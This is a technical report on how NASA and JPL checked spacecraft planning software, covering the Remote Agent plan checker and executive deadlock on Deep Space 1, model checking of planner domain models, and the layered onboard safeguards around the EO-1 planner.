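Suppose a plan has thrust from 0:00 to 6:00, idle from 6:00 to 7:00 and thrust from 7:00 to 12:00. The database finds the one idle segment, then searches for a thrust segment that starts at 7:00 and finds it. If the second thrust segment started at 7:10, the search would fail and the checker would report the idle segment as an error.

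A plan with no idle segments satisfies the constraint only because there is nothing to test, so the checker listed such passes separately. If an idle segment ran to the end of the plan, the thrust segment after it would belong to the next plan, so the checker provisionally accepted the constraint and recorded what the next plan would have to contain.

The testers could also see from the separate listing which constraints a plan had exercised. This was close to the coverage measure the team lacked, and Smith and colleagues later proposed counting exercised constraints as one such measure. They did not report the count for their own tests.

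Checking a typical plan took about two minutes, and over the campaign Feather and Smith checked thousands of test cases. When the developers changed the constraints, they reran the translator to get an up-to-date checker, and Feather had to correct the result only once. Building the translator had been harder than he expected because the planner's constraint language had many details that his pilot study had not covered.

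### How they tested the checker

Nobody proved the checker sound. Feather looked for mistakes in it by three methods.

He began with plans that a planning expert had already judged correct, so if the checker reported errors, the fault was probably his own. Real errors were rare, so a long list of reported errors nearly always meant that he had misread the constraint language.

When a checker misses an error, its output doesn't show it, and Feather and Smith found such cases the hardest to notice. They inserted errors into genuine plans and confirmed that the checker reported them. This is good evidence only that the checker catches the kinds of errors they inserted.

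The third method used the rationale that the Remote Agent's planner included in each plan, a record of which constraints it had taken into account for which activities. The checker independently determined which constraints applied and compared its list with the planner's. If the planner listed a constraint that the checker had not found relevant, the checker might be missing something. If the checker found a relevant constraint that the planner had not listed, either the checker had interpreted the rationale incorrectly or the planner had reached an acceptable plan for the wrong reason. Feather used these disagreements to debug his checker, and the planner's developers gained some assurance that the plans were right "for the right reasons".

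Because both lists came from the same constraints, the comparison could not reveal a shared-model error.

### A specification from outside the model

Checking a plan against the planner's own constraints shows whether the search engine obeyed its model, but search engine errors were the smaller part of the problem. Bernard and colleagues counted 233 problem reports about the planner between April 1997 and April 1999. Fewer than 10% concerned the search engine, the last of them in September 1998, while about 45% concerned the domain model.

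A badly written constraint can become a shared-model error. The Remote Agent's model had a rule that the spacecraft must not turn during a communication window, when its antenna has to stay pointed at Earth. Suppose the constraint had prohibited only turns that start during a window. A turn that starts five minutes before the window and lasts twenty minutes would satisfy this constraint but break the rule. The planner could schedule it, and a check against the same constraint would accept it.

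The constraint language made such mistakes more likely. It allowed only forms that the planner's search could handle, so the developers sometimes had to split one obvious rule into several constraints meant to have the same combined effect. Database queries had no such restriction, so in these cases Smith, a planning expert, wrote the original rule as a single query and ran it on the plans alongside the translated constraints. If the split had changed the rule's meaning, a plan could satisfy all the constraints but violate the original rule.

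The checker tested each plan against the model and against separate requirements that spacecraft engineers had reviewed in English. The engineers had not built the planner, but they could judge a sentence such as "the spacecraft never turns during a communication window" without learning how the planner represented turns.

These requirements were only partly independent. Smith and colleagues say that the planning team developed them and the engineers validated them. A misunderstanding in the team's model could therefore also appear in the requirements. A reviewer might not notice it, particularly if it was an omission, because a missing requirement is harder to spot than a wrong one.

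Chien raises the more general difficulty that a specification written to check a system may itself be wrong, and checking it would require yet another specification. Even so, a second description is useful even if nobody has verified it. When a plan satisfies one description and violates the other, at least one of them contains an error, and the plan shows where.

Running such a check in flight could also catch model errors that ground testing misses. On the ground, a separate requirement reveals an error in the model only if one of the test plans violates it. In the example, if none of the 289 cases produced a plan with a turn that ran into a communication window, the error would survive the campaign, even though the checker included the requirement that forbids such turns. Aboard the spacecraft, the checker would apply that requirement to every plan the planner produced, including the first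 one with such a turn.

### What a checker aboard could have caught

Smith and colleagues sorted the defects from the campaign into four types. The table's last column is this report's addition, based on whether each type leaves a visible error in a finished plan.

| Type of defect | Found by all-pairs and all-values cases | Found in other ways | Total | Could a checker aboard have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
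| Failure to converge | 32 | 1 | 33 | No, because there is no plan to check |
| Incorrect plan | 42 | 9 | 51 | Yes, if its rules cover the error |
| Interface | 28 | 24 | 52 | Only if the defect led to an incorrect plan and the checker had the right input |
| Engine | 27 | 30 | 57 | Only if the defect led to an incorrect plan, not to a crash or no plan |
| All | 129 | 64 | 193 | |

Of the 193 defects, 51 (26%) produced incorrect plans, which a plan checker is meant to catch. If every interface and engine defect had also produced an incorrect plan, the total would be 160 (83%). The true number must be well below 160, because a planner that crashes or receives a garbled file will often return no plan. The remaining 33 defects (17%) were failures to converge.

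The 51 are a biased sample, though. The team relied mostly on the checker to recognise incorrect plans, so an incorrect plan that broke none of the checker's rules would not appear in the table. The table therefore doesn't show how often a checker in flight would have missed an incorrect plan.

The generated cases found 88% of the defects in the first two rows but only half of those in the other two. Of the 129 defects they found, changing one parameter at a time accounted for 104, and all-pairs testing added 25, 12 of which were failures to converge. Smith and colleagues suggest that a planner often runs out of time because several constraints interact, and that changing a single value is less likely to cause this.

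Smith and colleagues put 30% of the planner's defects under "engine", while Bernard and colleagues put fewer than 10% there. The two groups share some authors and evidently sorted the reports differently, but neither publication defines the term precisely enough to show how. If the higher figure is the better one, a check against the planner's own model would have been more useful than it seemed in the previous section.

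The generated test cases missed nine defects that produced incorrect plans. These were found in other ways, for example during development, and are the best indication of what might have remained in the planner at launch. An onboard checker would have had to deal with defects of this kind.

### Why the checker stayed on the ground

Feather and Smith, Smith and colleagues, and Bernard and colleagues all treat the checker as a test oracle, a program that decides whether an output is correct. None of them explains why it was left out of the flight software or discusses running it in space.

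Lack of time is unlikely to have prevented the team from running the checker on board. The checks took two minutes on the ground, and the probe's processor may have been much slower, but the executive allowed at least an hour for each plan. Rejecting a plan would not have been a problem either, since the spacecraft already waited in a harmless idle state until it had one. Memory is a more likely obstacle. The Remote Agent was allowed 32 megabytes and used up to 29 in tests, and the checker ran on a research database called AP5. The team would also have had to test the checker as flight software, at a time when its board was refusing even small corrections.

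The project relied on other safeguards. A single command, from the ground or from the probe's own fault protection, would shut down the Remote Agent. Before the flight, subsystem engineers reviewed the software's behavior in the expected scenarios, and an automatic check compared these runs with the flight rules. This was reasonable for a two-day experiment with people watching, but would be less so for a planner that ran for years.

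### Two runs in May 1999

Deep Space 1 had a fault of its own on 6 May and went into safe mode. Recovery took a week. To save time, the project dropped a 12-hour confidence-building run and went directly to the two-day scenario. On 17 May, at 11:04 a.m. California time, the probe's radio data confirmed that the scenario had begun.

The team soon became worried because the planner was backtracking far more than it had the day before on a ground computer, under conditions that everyone took to be identical. It still found a correct plan. The team later traced the difference to a file of asteroid targets that differed between the probe and the ground, so the planner had solved a slightly different problem from the one they had rehearsed. Bernard and colleagues took this as a sign that the planner could handle late changes. It also shows how little a rehearsal can guarantee, since even the first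 problem in flight was new.

The run went as intended through a simulated camera fault and a new plan. At about seven the next morning, the team noticed that the engine was still thrusting when the Remote Agent should have stopped it. The executive had halted, but the rest of the software and the spacecraft were healthy. The team collected what information it could and ended the run, which had met about 70% of its objectives.

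By that afternoon the developers had found the cause, an error in the executive, and they soon had a correction ready. The project declined to send it because it had not been tested enough and the error was very unlikely to recur. The team instead wrote a six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives, tested it overnight and ran it on 21 May. During the run, a message with a sensor reading was lost before it reached the Remote Agent, which left the agent with a wrong estimate of the engine's state. The wrong estimate did no harm, and the run met the remaining objectives. Nobody found out why the message was lost. A plan checker would not have caught the problem either, since it would have used the same wrong estimate.

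The two runs lasted about 48 hours in total, according to Chien. The planner showed no faults during them, as Smith and colleagues report, but this is weak evidence of its reliability because the scenarios called for only a few plans. If there were five, a planner that got one plan in ten wrong would still have had a 59% chance of getting them all right.

### The deadlock

The executive ran several threads, sequences of instructions that the processor switches between. Two of them took turns, each signalling the other when it had finished. To avoid sleeping through a signal, a thread compared a counter of signals with the value it had last seen and slept only if the counter had not changed.

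1. The first thread looked at the counter, saw no new signal and decided to sleep.
2. Before it did so, the processor switched to the second thread, which sent its signal.
3. The first thread then went to sleep, to wait for a signal that had already come.
4. The second thread waited for the first, which would not send anything until it woke.

This is a deadlock, in which each thread waits for something that only the other can provide. The remedy is to put checking the counter and going to sleep in one critical section, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that the gap between the two steps was so short that the error had not appeared in over 300 hours of testing the whole system.

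No check on plans would have caught the executive's failure to stop the engine. By every account, the planner had worked properly and its plan included the instruction to stop the engine, so a sound checker would have been right to accept the plan.

In April and May 1997, Havelund and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center had already found the same mistake in another part of the executive using a different technique, model checking. A model checker automatically searches every state of a system model for violations of a stated property. It tries every order in which the threads could take their steps, whereas a test follows only one.

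The group first had to reduce about 3,000 lines of the executive's code to a 500-line model in the language of SPIN, a model checker, because SPIN's search needs a finite and fairly small number of states. The reduction took about twelve person-weeks. In the executive, a lock is a task's claim on some condition of the spacecraft, such as the camera being on. The group stated two properties: that a task releases all its locks before it ends, and that if a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it stops. The searches covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took at most 20 seconds each.

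Havelund and colleagues found five errors, one of which only wasted computing time. Another, in a routine that watched for failed conditions, had the same pattern as the later deadlock. The routine checked for new events and then went to sleep, missing an event that arrived in between. The researchers had simplified the code by judgement, without proof, so their model might have left out other errors, but all five were real. The executive's developers acknowledged that testing would probably not have found them.

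After the flight, the group set out to find the error without help from the people who had already diagnosed it. It received the source code on the Friday of the second run. Some members picked out about 700 lines that looked suspicious, and the others, without being told where the suspected error was, wrote a small model of those lines in Java. Java PathFinder translated the model for the model checker SPIN, which reported the deadlock on Sunday morning.

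The test was not entirely blind, because the group knew that the failure involved communication between two processes, and members of both teams noticed how much the code resembled the error from 1997. The model checker confirmed what experienced readers of the code already suspected, but it also produced the exact order of events behind the failure, which hundreds of hours of testing had not done.

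The 1997 analysis did not cover the code that failed in flight, because the developers wrote that code after the analysis ended. The analysis was also a trial of the technique, and the group had neither the task nor the staff to verify the whole executive.

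## NASA's attempts to verify planners and their models, 1998–2010

The group at NASA's Ames Research Center that model-checked the Remote Agent's executive also worked on its planner. Pecheur, a member of the group, proposed verifying a planner's search engine and its domain model with different techniques. The engine uses a few published algorithms, and he wanted its designers to prove it correct with a theorem prover, a program that helps a specialist build a formal proof. He wanted the engineers who write each mission's model to check it themselves with a model checker, which runs without expert guidance once a program can translate the model.

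In the notation used earlier, the theorem prover would show that P(x) obeys M, and the model checker would show that M entails R. The group started on the second task in 1998. None of the projects Pecheur surveyed in 2000 attempted the first task. Much later, researchers outside NASA proved a planner correct in a proof assistant.

### Translating a planner's model

To use a model checker, someone has to translate the planner's model and the property to check into the checker's input language, then translate any violation back into terms the modeller knows. Pecheur expected this to be much easier for a domain model than for ordinary code. Most of the effort in the 1997 study of the executive had gone into reducing the code to something a model checker could search. A domain model is already short and abstract, so it mainly needs a change of notation.

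Penix, Pecheur and Havelund tried model checking in 1998 on a small model of an autonomous robot. They translated the model by hand into the languages of three model checkers, following rules that a program could have applied. SMV checked it in 0.05 seconds, while SPIN and Murphi each took about 30 seconds. The checks exposed several flaws that testing had missed. Pecheur does not say how many flaws there were or how large the model was.

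SPIN and Murphi examine states one at a time. This suits a program that can do only a few things next, but a planner's model permits every combination it doesn't rule out, so each state leads to a great many others. SMV, a symbolic model checker, uses formulas to describe whole sets of states. In a system with 20 switches, for example, the formula "switch 1 is on" covers 524,288 states. But the formulas can grow exponentially in bad cases, so a 600-fold advantage on one small model may not hold for a large one.

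The best evidence that model checking could handle large models came from another part of the Remote Agent, the diagnosis program Livingstone. With Reid Simmons of Carnegie Mellon University, the Ames group wrote a program that translated Livingstone's models into SMV. Engineers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center used the translator on their model of a plant for making rocket propellant from the Martian atmosphere. The model had about 10^50 states, and SMV checked it in under a minute, whereas checking the states one by one at a million a second would have taken more than 10^36 years.

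SMV could do this because the model was broad but shallow, with every state at most three steps from the start. Livingstone's models also reduce each measurement to a few values, such as high, medium and low, and leave out durations, which a planner's model has to include.

### Adding time

Pecheur's slides *Formal Verification of Autonomous Systems* give the example of a planner constraint that requires a robot to start work on a hole 10 to 20 time units before the hole is fixed. The model checkers in the 1998 experiment could represent the order of these two events but not the time between them. They could detect a model that let the hole be fixed before the robot arrived, but not one that gave the robot two time units for a job that takes ten.

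*Verification of plan models using UPPAAL*, by Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund, uses a model checker that handles time. Muscettola was one of the developers of the Remote Agent's planner. UPPAAL works on timed automata, which are diagrams of states joined by arrows. Clocks run while the system stays in a state, and conditions on the clocks determine when it may or must leave.

In the example, a rover collects a rock. The rover has four possible states: at the spacecraft, driving to the rock, picking it up and driving back. The rock has two states, on the ground and aboard the rover. The translation turns each of the planner's constraints into a feature of the diagram.

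| Constraint in the planner's model | Form in the timed automaton |
|---|---|
| Picking up the rock takes 3 to 9 time units | A clock starts at zero when the pickup starts; the rover may not leave the state before 3 and must leave by 9 |
| A pickup comes straight after a drive to the rock | The only arrow into "picking up" comes from "driving to the rock" |
| After a pickup, the rover drives back or drives to a rock again | The arrow out of "picking up" splits in two |
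| The rock is aboard from the moment the pickup ends | The rover's diagram and the rock's diagram must change state together |

The rover may wait at the spacecraft for up to 10 units, and the drive takes 5 to 20. The planner therefore calculates that the rock will be aboard between 0 + 5 + 3 = 8 and 10 + 20 + 9 = 39 units after the start.

Khatib and colleagues used UPPAAL to check whether the rock could ever be aboard. UPPAAL found that it could and produced a sequence of states as evidence: at the spacecraft, driving to the rock, picking it up, and driving back. The planner's own plan has the same steps. A planning goal can thus be checked as a property, and the sequence that satisfies it is a plan.

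This makes the model checker a second planner, and Khatib and colleagues proposed using it to test the first. The test would help explain why a planner had returned no plan, which was the slowest problem to diagnose in the Remote Agent campaign. If UPPAAL finds a sequence when the planner finds no plan, the planner has failed on a solvable problem. If UPPAAL searches every state and finds no sequence, the goals are impossible under the translated model. But UPPAAL also has to search, so it can run out of time or memory for the same reasons as the planner.

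The method works only on small models. Khatib and colleagues wrote that complete planning models were "much too complex" to translate and that someone would have to build simplified versions. This weakens Pecheur's hope of a direct translation, at least for models that include time. As in the study of the executive, simplifying takes manual work and leaves doubt about the result, because it may omit the part of the model that contains an error.

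### Plans that the model allows

An engineer can also specify what no plan should ever do and have a model checker search for a plan that does it. In 2005 a group at JPL did this with models written for ASPEN, the laboratory's own planner. A program translated each model for the model checker SPIN, which searched for undesirable plans that the model permitted. The group left out time, which it found unnecessary for the properties it cared about.

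The Remote Agent's plan checker examined only the plans that the planner produced in tests, whereas the model checker searches directly for a bad plan. It can therefore find a missing constraint even if the planner's heuristics have so far kept it from producing the bad plans that the constraint would rule out. A later change to the heuristics could lead the planner to produce one.

This search finds some bad plans that no planner would return. Shrinah and Eder (2018), in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties*, point out that a model checker working without a goal explores everything the model allows, whereas a sound planner returns only plans that reach a goal. They therefore include the goal in the check.

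The rover example includes such a case. After the pickup, the rover can set off for a rock again, but the model contains only one rock, which is already aboard. The rover can then begin a second pickup but never finish it, because the pickup has to end at the moment the rock comes aboard. A search for dead ends would report this, although a sound planner would never schedule the second pickup. The report would still be of some use, since it would show the modeller that the model cannot describe a trip for two rocks. On a model with hundreds of constraints, though, someone would have to separate the real errors from many such reports.

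### A true model and a correct engine

An engineer can trace an error found by a model checker to the model or to the translation. Pecheur noted that doubt remains when the checker finds no errors. A property that holds for a system of four components may fail with five, and the checker searches only the size it is given. He accepted the description of model checking as a way of proving systems wrong.

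The model can also be consistent but wrong. One property in Pecheur's survey is that a certain temperature is high whenever a certain heater is on. SMV can prove that the Livingstone model implies this, but not that the real heater can warm the part on a cold Martian morning. Brat and Jonsson's *Challenges in verification and validation of autonomous systems for space exploration* makes the same point about the programs that control a rover's hardware, which assume that the hardware behaves in certain ways. A test rig can check those assumptions only if the rig itself is accurate. Brat and Jonsson concluded that field tests were unavoidable, and that even these only approximate the conditions on Mars.

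A true model is not enough either, because the engine may disobey it or find no plan in time.

Pecheur also wanted to check the engine and the model together. He thought a model checker could not do this, because someone would first have to write a simplified version of the engine and all its data. He proposed "analytic testing" instead, in which the real engine runs against a simulated spacecraft and a program controls the run as a model checker would. At each point with two possible outcomes, such as a valve sticking or not, the program saves the state, tries one outcome, then returns and tries the other. This avoids translation errors, but running the real code is slow, so testers can explore only a few scenarios. The Ames group later built a tool of this kind for Livingstone and tried it on problems from NASA applications, but the method remained a proposal for planners.

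### Two other proposals, 2003 and 2004

In 2003, researchers at a NASA software engineering workshop proposed using model checking during spacecraft operation to verify autonomy software, such as planning and scheduling algorithms. Their case study was FireSat, an imaginary fire-spotting satellite that mission design textbooks use as an example.

Model checking is a smaller problem in flight than before it, because the spacecraft knows its current state and goals, and the checker no longer has to allow for every possible combination. The result covers only the present situation, so the method resembles checking each plan. It takes more computation, though, because the spacecraft has to search many possible behaviours, whereas a plan checker steps through one. Pecheur had considered something similar for software that changes itself in flight. Such software would have to verify each change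 before adopting it, and he warned that this might leave very little time and memory for the verification.

Gat, a JPL researcher who had worked on the prototype of the Remote Agent, took a more sceptical view. *Autonomy software verification and validation might not be as hard as it seems* (Gat, 2004) argues that the field had exaggerated the difficulty of the problem. Any software of reasonable size has far too many states to test individually, yet engineers have flown such software for decades. They divide the states into a manageable number of equivalence classes, groups within which the software behaves in essentially the same way, and test each class. Gat saw no reason why autonomy software should be different.

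In its last round of tests, the Remote Agent team chose start times around the moments when the plan's structure would change, and this small sample exposed two new bugs.

But testers have to know where one class ends and the next begins. In conventional flight software, programmers wrote most of those boundaries into the code, where others can read them. In a planner, they come from the interaction of constraints. A small change in the input usually changes the plan slightly, but at some points it produces a completely different plan, and nothing in the code marks those points. For the Remote Agent bug that depended on three quantities at once, an equation would have defined the class, as Gat would expect, but the developers could find that equation only after they had found the bug.

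Classes of inputs also do not distinguish runs that differ only in thread timing. Pecheur pointed out that the same inputs can then lead to different behaviour, so a test that succeeds once may fail the next time. The deadlock in the executive depended on thread timing in this way. Gat's argument is therefore stronger for the planner, which Pecheur considered an essentially sequential program, than for the executive.

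### A technique for each part, 2005

In 2005 Brat and Jonsson, at Ames, wrote that research on verifying this kind of software had "yielded little practical results". They aimed to produce practical results with a system that had a planner called EUROPA, descended from the Remote Agent's planner; an executive that ran plans written in a language called PLEXIL; and CLARAty, a library of programs for controlling robots. Their plan identified the kinds of errors and the verification techniques relevant to each part, which Brat also lists in *Software Verification for Space Applications*.

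| Part | Errors to look for | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Planning engine | Mistakes in handling the lists and trees that hold a plan | Static analysis, symbolic execution, advanced testing |
| Domain model | Ambiguities, contradictions, omissions, unmet requirements | Symbolic model checking |
| Executive and hardware control | Crashes, breaches of safety properties, errors at the interfaces | Static analysis, model checking, proofs about each component |

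Static analysis examines a program's text without running it, looking for operations that could fail, such as reading past the end of a list or using a variable that has no value yet. Brat and Jonsson chose it because, in NASA's experience, these were the most common programming errors. Some analysers cover every possible execution but raise false alarms, and an analyser that marks half of a program's operations as possibly dangerous saves the testers no work.

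Planners are hard for these tools to analyse because they build plans from lists and trees that grow during the search. Conventional flight software is easier because it allocates all its memory at startup and keeps its data in fixed-size arrays. Brat and Jonsson thought it "somewhat futile" to search the same enormous space that the planner searches. They expected to rely instead on abstraction, in which an analyser tracks one property and approximates the rest, and on new methods for particular kinds of list.

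Even complete success here would have proved less than Pecheur wanted from a theorem prover. Static analysis of this kind shows that the engine does not crash, but it does not show that P(x) obeys M. For example, an engine that never reads past the end of a list can still schedule a drive during a radio pass.

To verify the system as a whole, NASA researchers proved properties of one component at a time. Suppose the rover must never drive during a radio pass, and the executive may delay any activity by up to ten minutes. One proof shows that the planner always ends a drive at least ten minutes before a pass. A second shows that, if plans have this gap, the executive never drives during a pass. Neither proof has to consider every combination of planner and executive states. If engineers later replace the planner, they only have to redo the first proof.

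In *A Robust Compositional Architecture for Autonomous Systems* (2006), Brat, Denney and colleagues reported trying component-by-component proofs on models of spacecraft docking. The method found small assumptions automatically and checked the properties very quickly, while conventional model checking of the full models took a lot of time and computing power. The team was also applying static analysis to some modules of EUROPA but gave no results. The planner and CLARAty had together operated a JPL test rover in simulation.

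Engineers had written the planner's model of that rover by hand, from the specification of CLARAty's commands. Brat and colleagues hoped to generate much of it automatically, which would remove copying errors, though they still expected experts to add the flight rules. They had already generated some control software from formal specifications. Becker and Smith of Kestrel Technology, in the 2005 workshop volume edited by Fox and colleagues, described a tool that generated whole schedulers, about 100,000 lines of code in a few minutes. The tool did not guarantee that the code matched the model. They suggested that it could also produce a proof for a certifying authority to check, much as in Necula's scheme for programs from untrusted sources.

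### What survived the cancellation

Brat writes that the 2005 project was cancelled at the end of that year but does not explain why. The 2006 paper, which describes an effort that had "only recently been started", came out after the project had ended.

Its main investigators and much of its software moved to a new project, Autonomy for Operations, which served Constellation, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. The new project aimed for automation that kept people involved, such as software that helps controllers and crew work through a procedure. The executive did best of the 2005 system's parts. Brat lists five efforts to validate the procedures that the executive and human operators would carry out, including a formal definition of PLEXIL's behaviour and model checking of individual procedures.

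Work on the planner continued on a smaller scale. For the domain model, the group designed a simpler modelling language and set out to translate it automatically for the SAL model checker. They still had to work out how to represent time without making the search too large, which had also been an open question for Khatib and colleagues. For the planner itself, Brat's list includes tests but no longer includes static analysis of the code.

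The tests were better designed than the Remote Agent's in one respect, because they offered a measure of coverage that the earlier team had lacked, at least for the written flight rules. The group planned to write each rule in formal logic and derive from it the situations that a test suite has to cover. For example, if the rover must not drive during a radio pass or with cold motors, the suite needs one case in which only the pass forbids the drive and another in which only the cold motors do. A program would convert each case into goals for EUROPA, run the planner and compare its plans with the rule. The method extends a standard that American regulators require for testing aircraft software.

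This was closer to Gat's recommendation than to Pecheur's, because each test case represents a class of situations, and people choose the classes from the rules. It did not prove the engine correct, and it would not test a rule that nobody had written down.

By 2010 some researchers were applying model checking to the planner's output. Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, who worked on Mars Express, checked flexible plans, in which an activity has a range of allowed start times and the executive picks one during the run. Checking a single timetable isn't enough to show that a flexible plan is correct, because the plan permits many timetables. A model checker can search all of them, and there are far fewer timetables in one plan than there are plans allowed by a domain model.

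## Onboard checks around the Earth Observing One planner, 2003–2017

While researchers at Ames tried to prove planners and their models correct, JPL put a planner into routine use without such a proof. The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment added a planner to Earth Observing One (EO-1), a NASA satellite that had been in orbit since November 2000. EO-1 had no separate plan checker either, but several layers of software and procedure between the planner and the satellite's hardware could each stop a bad command.

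### A satellite that changed its own schedule

EO-1 carried Hyperion, an instrument that recorded the ground in many narrow bands of visible and infrared light. After Hyperion took an image, programs aboard the satellite searched 12 of those bands for clouds, floodwater, ice or the heat of fresh lava. If they detected a new lava flow on Mount Etna, for example, they gave the planner the goal of photographing it again. If they detected nothing new, the satellite could discard the image and turn to another target. According to JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report*, this cut the time to react to an event from several days to several hours.

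The planner, CASPER, kept one plan up to date by repairing it, whereas the Remote Agent's planner had built each plan from nothing. When a goal or the satellite's state changed, CASPER listed the conflicts in the current plan, such as more images than the recorder could hold. It chose one conflict and tried a change that might remove it, such as deleting a low-priority image, and repeated this until no conflicts remained. This took tens of minutes on the satellite's slow processor, and the team kept the model to a handful of resources so that repairs would not take longer. Operators on the ground still managed the satellite's orbit and the spinning wheels that turn it, and sent up a table of when it would pass over each target.

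One activity in the plan could require hundreds of commands. The executive, built with the SCL (Spacecraft Command Language) package, expanded each activity into commands, sent them and checked their effects. It reacted within seconds.

Chien puts the software at over 100,000 lines, mainly in C and C++. At the defect rates he quotes, excluding those from the military survey, between 10 and 140 defects would have remained in it.

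### Five places to stop a bad command

Chien lists five layers that could each enforce a flight rule: operating procedures, the planner, the executive, the satellite's original flight software and the hardware. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) shows how the first four dealt with two hazards.

| Layer | An instrument stays on and overheats | An open instrument faces the Sun |
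|---|---|---|
| Operating procedures | Find the switch-off command after each switch-on command and check the time between them | Check where the satellite points while the covers are open |
| Planner | Every observation includes both commands, close enough together | Schedule turns only while the covers are closed |
| Executive | Switch the instrument off if it has been on too long | Refuse to run a turn while the covers are open |
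| Flight software | Fault protection shuts the instrument down | Fault protection puts the satellite in its safe mode |

Hyperion could stay on for at most 19 minutes. If a bug in the planner leaves out the switch-off command, operators can catch the error only if they see the plan in advance, and the satellite may have changed the plan while out of contact. The executive's rule then times the instrument and switches it off. If that rule also fails, fault protection, which monitors Hyperion's temperature rather than its time on, shuts the instrument down when it gets too hot (Tran, Chien and colleagues, *Safe Agents in Space*, 2005).

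This difference matters if the limit itself is wrong. If someone had entered 29 minutes in both the planner's model and the executive's, neither would have rejected a 25-minute run, and only the temperature limit would have protected the instrument.

The executive sent its commands through a single piece of software, the bridge, which operators could close to cut the planner off. The flight software treated commands from the bridge like commands from the ground and rejected any that would endanger the satellite. Cichy and colleagues wrote that this fault protection was "not foolproof" and that the autonomy software should never command a hazardous state.

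The published analysis of the two hazards has no entry for the hardware, but the satellite's two processors provided one safeguard. The planner and executive ran on the data recorder's processor and could affect the main processor only by sending it commands. A planner that overwrote memory could still have damaged the executive's checks, because the executive ran on the same processor.

### Checks generated from the planner's model

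The team wrote many of the executive's checks by program. A code generator read the planner's domain model and translated three kinds of constraint.

- If an activity used a resource, the executive checked that enough of it was available. For example, the recorder could hold 63 files, so before a recording the executive added the new files to the existing ones and compared the total with 63.
- If an activity needed the satellite to be in some state, the executive checked that state first.
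- If activities had to follow one another, the generated script ran them in that order.

For the calibration of Hyperion, the model and the check, without their notation, were:

```
Planner's model
   calibrating Hyperion requires
      recorder mode = record
      cover = closed

Generated check
   before calibrating Hyperion, verify within 5 seconds that
      recorder mode = record  and  cover = closed
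```

Cichy and colleagues write in both their text and their code comments that the cover must be open, but the model and the generated check both require it to be closed. This may be only a slip in the description. But the generator translates the constraint, not the comments, so if the constraint had been wrong, the executive would have enforced the same mistake, which is a shared-model error.

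The generated checks could catch other errors. If a defect in the search made the planner schedule a calibration while the recorder was on standby, the executive would not start it. Nor would it start a command that was planned correctly if the satellite's state had since changed so that the command's requirements were no longer met. The executive received data about the satellite four times a second and compared each command's requirements with the latest values. A plan checker that examines the plan an hour earlier can use only predicted values.

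However, the executive did not generally model the future. In the earlier rover example, the battery starts with 100 watt-hours and must not fall below 40, and the plan is to drive, take an image and make a relay pass. A plan checker rejects this plan before it starts. An executive that checks each activity in turn accepts the drive and the image, then refuses the relay pass when only 55 watt-hours remain. This protects the battery but leaves the rover with an image it can't send.

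JPL also reports that the executive skipped several checks for time-critical commands because data from the satellite did not always arrive fast enough. For those commands, the executive was no safer than a sequence stored in advance.

Engineers had written the flight software's limits by hand and tested them before the experiment, and the satellite had already flown with them for about three years. A mistake in the planner's model could not change them. The limits and the model were not fully independent, though, because the modellers had consulted the fault protection documents, reasoning that acceptable operations should never trigger fault protection. If those documents had omitted a hazard, the model could have omitted it too.

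### Eighty hazards and three kinds of test

Before the new software flew, specialists in each subsystem studied the commands it could issue and listed the ways it could harm the satellite, over 80 according to Chien. They proposed safeguards for each hazard at every layer, and the team implemented all those that took reasonable effort.

Unlike the Remote Agent's developers, the team also had three years of records from the same spacecraft. They had the planner produce command sequences for past observations and compared these with the sequences that operators had sent. If two commands came in a different order, the model might be missing a constraint. They also replayed recorded data through the software to see whether its state changed as the model predicted.

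Cichy and colleagues counted 36 parameters that could vary between tests. Testing just two values of each would require over 68 billion cases, each taking a few hours. They varied the parameters around an expected scenario, as the Remote Agent team had done, and built three sets of tests.

1. The baseline tests ran the expected scenario itself: up to five images, a downlink to the ground, and the clearing of the recorder.
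2. The stochastic tests drew parameter values at random. An image normally lasted about 8 seconds, for example, but a test could ask for one lasting 3 seconds, or for an extreme of zero or 60. The distributions put about 95% of the values within the range that the team considered acceptable, and other sets favoured values outside it.
3. The environmental tests changed the satellite's state during the run, sometimes at moments unconnected with any command, to imitate faults and other surprises.

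Each case covered seven days of operations. In the first six months the team simulated more than six years, or about 300 cases. A new version could fly only after it had run without a detected failure for a simulated year on workstations, a month on faster versions of flight-type computers and a week on copies of the satellite's computer.

Much of this testing had the weakness of checking a model against itself. On the faster machines, the simulator compared the software's behaviour with the constraints in the planner's model. The team therefore wrote a second program, the safety monitor, without using the planner's or the executive's model. It read the final commands the software produced and tracked the satellite's state from them. The team treated any command that broke a safety or operating constraint as a high-priority defect.

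The safety monitor is the closest thing on EO-1 to the checker in the theory. Its list of constraints came from the same reviews as the models, so it could detect a constraint that a modeller had mistranslated but not one that every reviewer had missed. Cichy and colleagues describe it as a test tool and do not propose running it in orbit.

Reich and Chien (2025) judged in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* that mainly scenario-based testing would not be enough for Perseverance. They considered a Mars rover far more complex than EO-1, with less predictable surroundings and activities.

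### From six months to more than twelve years

The team handed control to the software in stages. In July 2003 the executive ran plans that the planner had produced on the ground. In January 2004 the satellite planned and took a science image by itself, and by April it had analysed an image and chosen a follow-up. JPL had planned a six-month demonstration, but EO-1's operators adopted the software as their main system in November 2004 and kept it until the mission ended in 2017.

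The yearly cost of running EO-1 fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million, and JPL attributes about half of the savings to the software. Chien said in the Space.com article *Autonomous Software Improves Data Flow* that the savings had probably led to the mission's extension to October 2007.

By July 2005 JPL had counted about 25 anomalies, four of which each caused the loss of an image. The satellite had taken about 2,700 images autonomously by then, so it had lost roughly one in 700. The most common cause of the anomalies was an incorrect model of the satellite, which fits what Fox and colleagues had reported about planners in general. Chien adds that few of the anomalies were ordinary coding errors, such as mishandled memory.

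Model errors were also the easiest to repair. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues explain in *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* that the team could correct the model by sending up one file and restarting the software. A whole new version of the software took three weeks to send and days to check out, and the team managed only four in about 18 months. For later versions they gave up exhaustive testing, which had taken months for little benefit, and tested only what had changed. Anomalies were generally more frequent after a new version. Broader tests might have caught some of them, but not those caused by simulator errors.

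### Four anomalies

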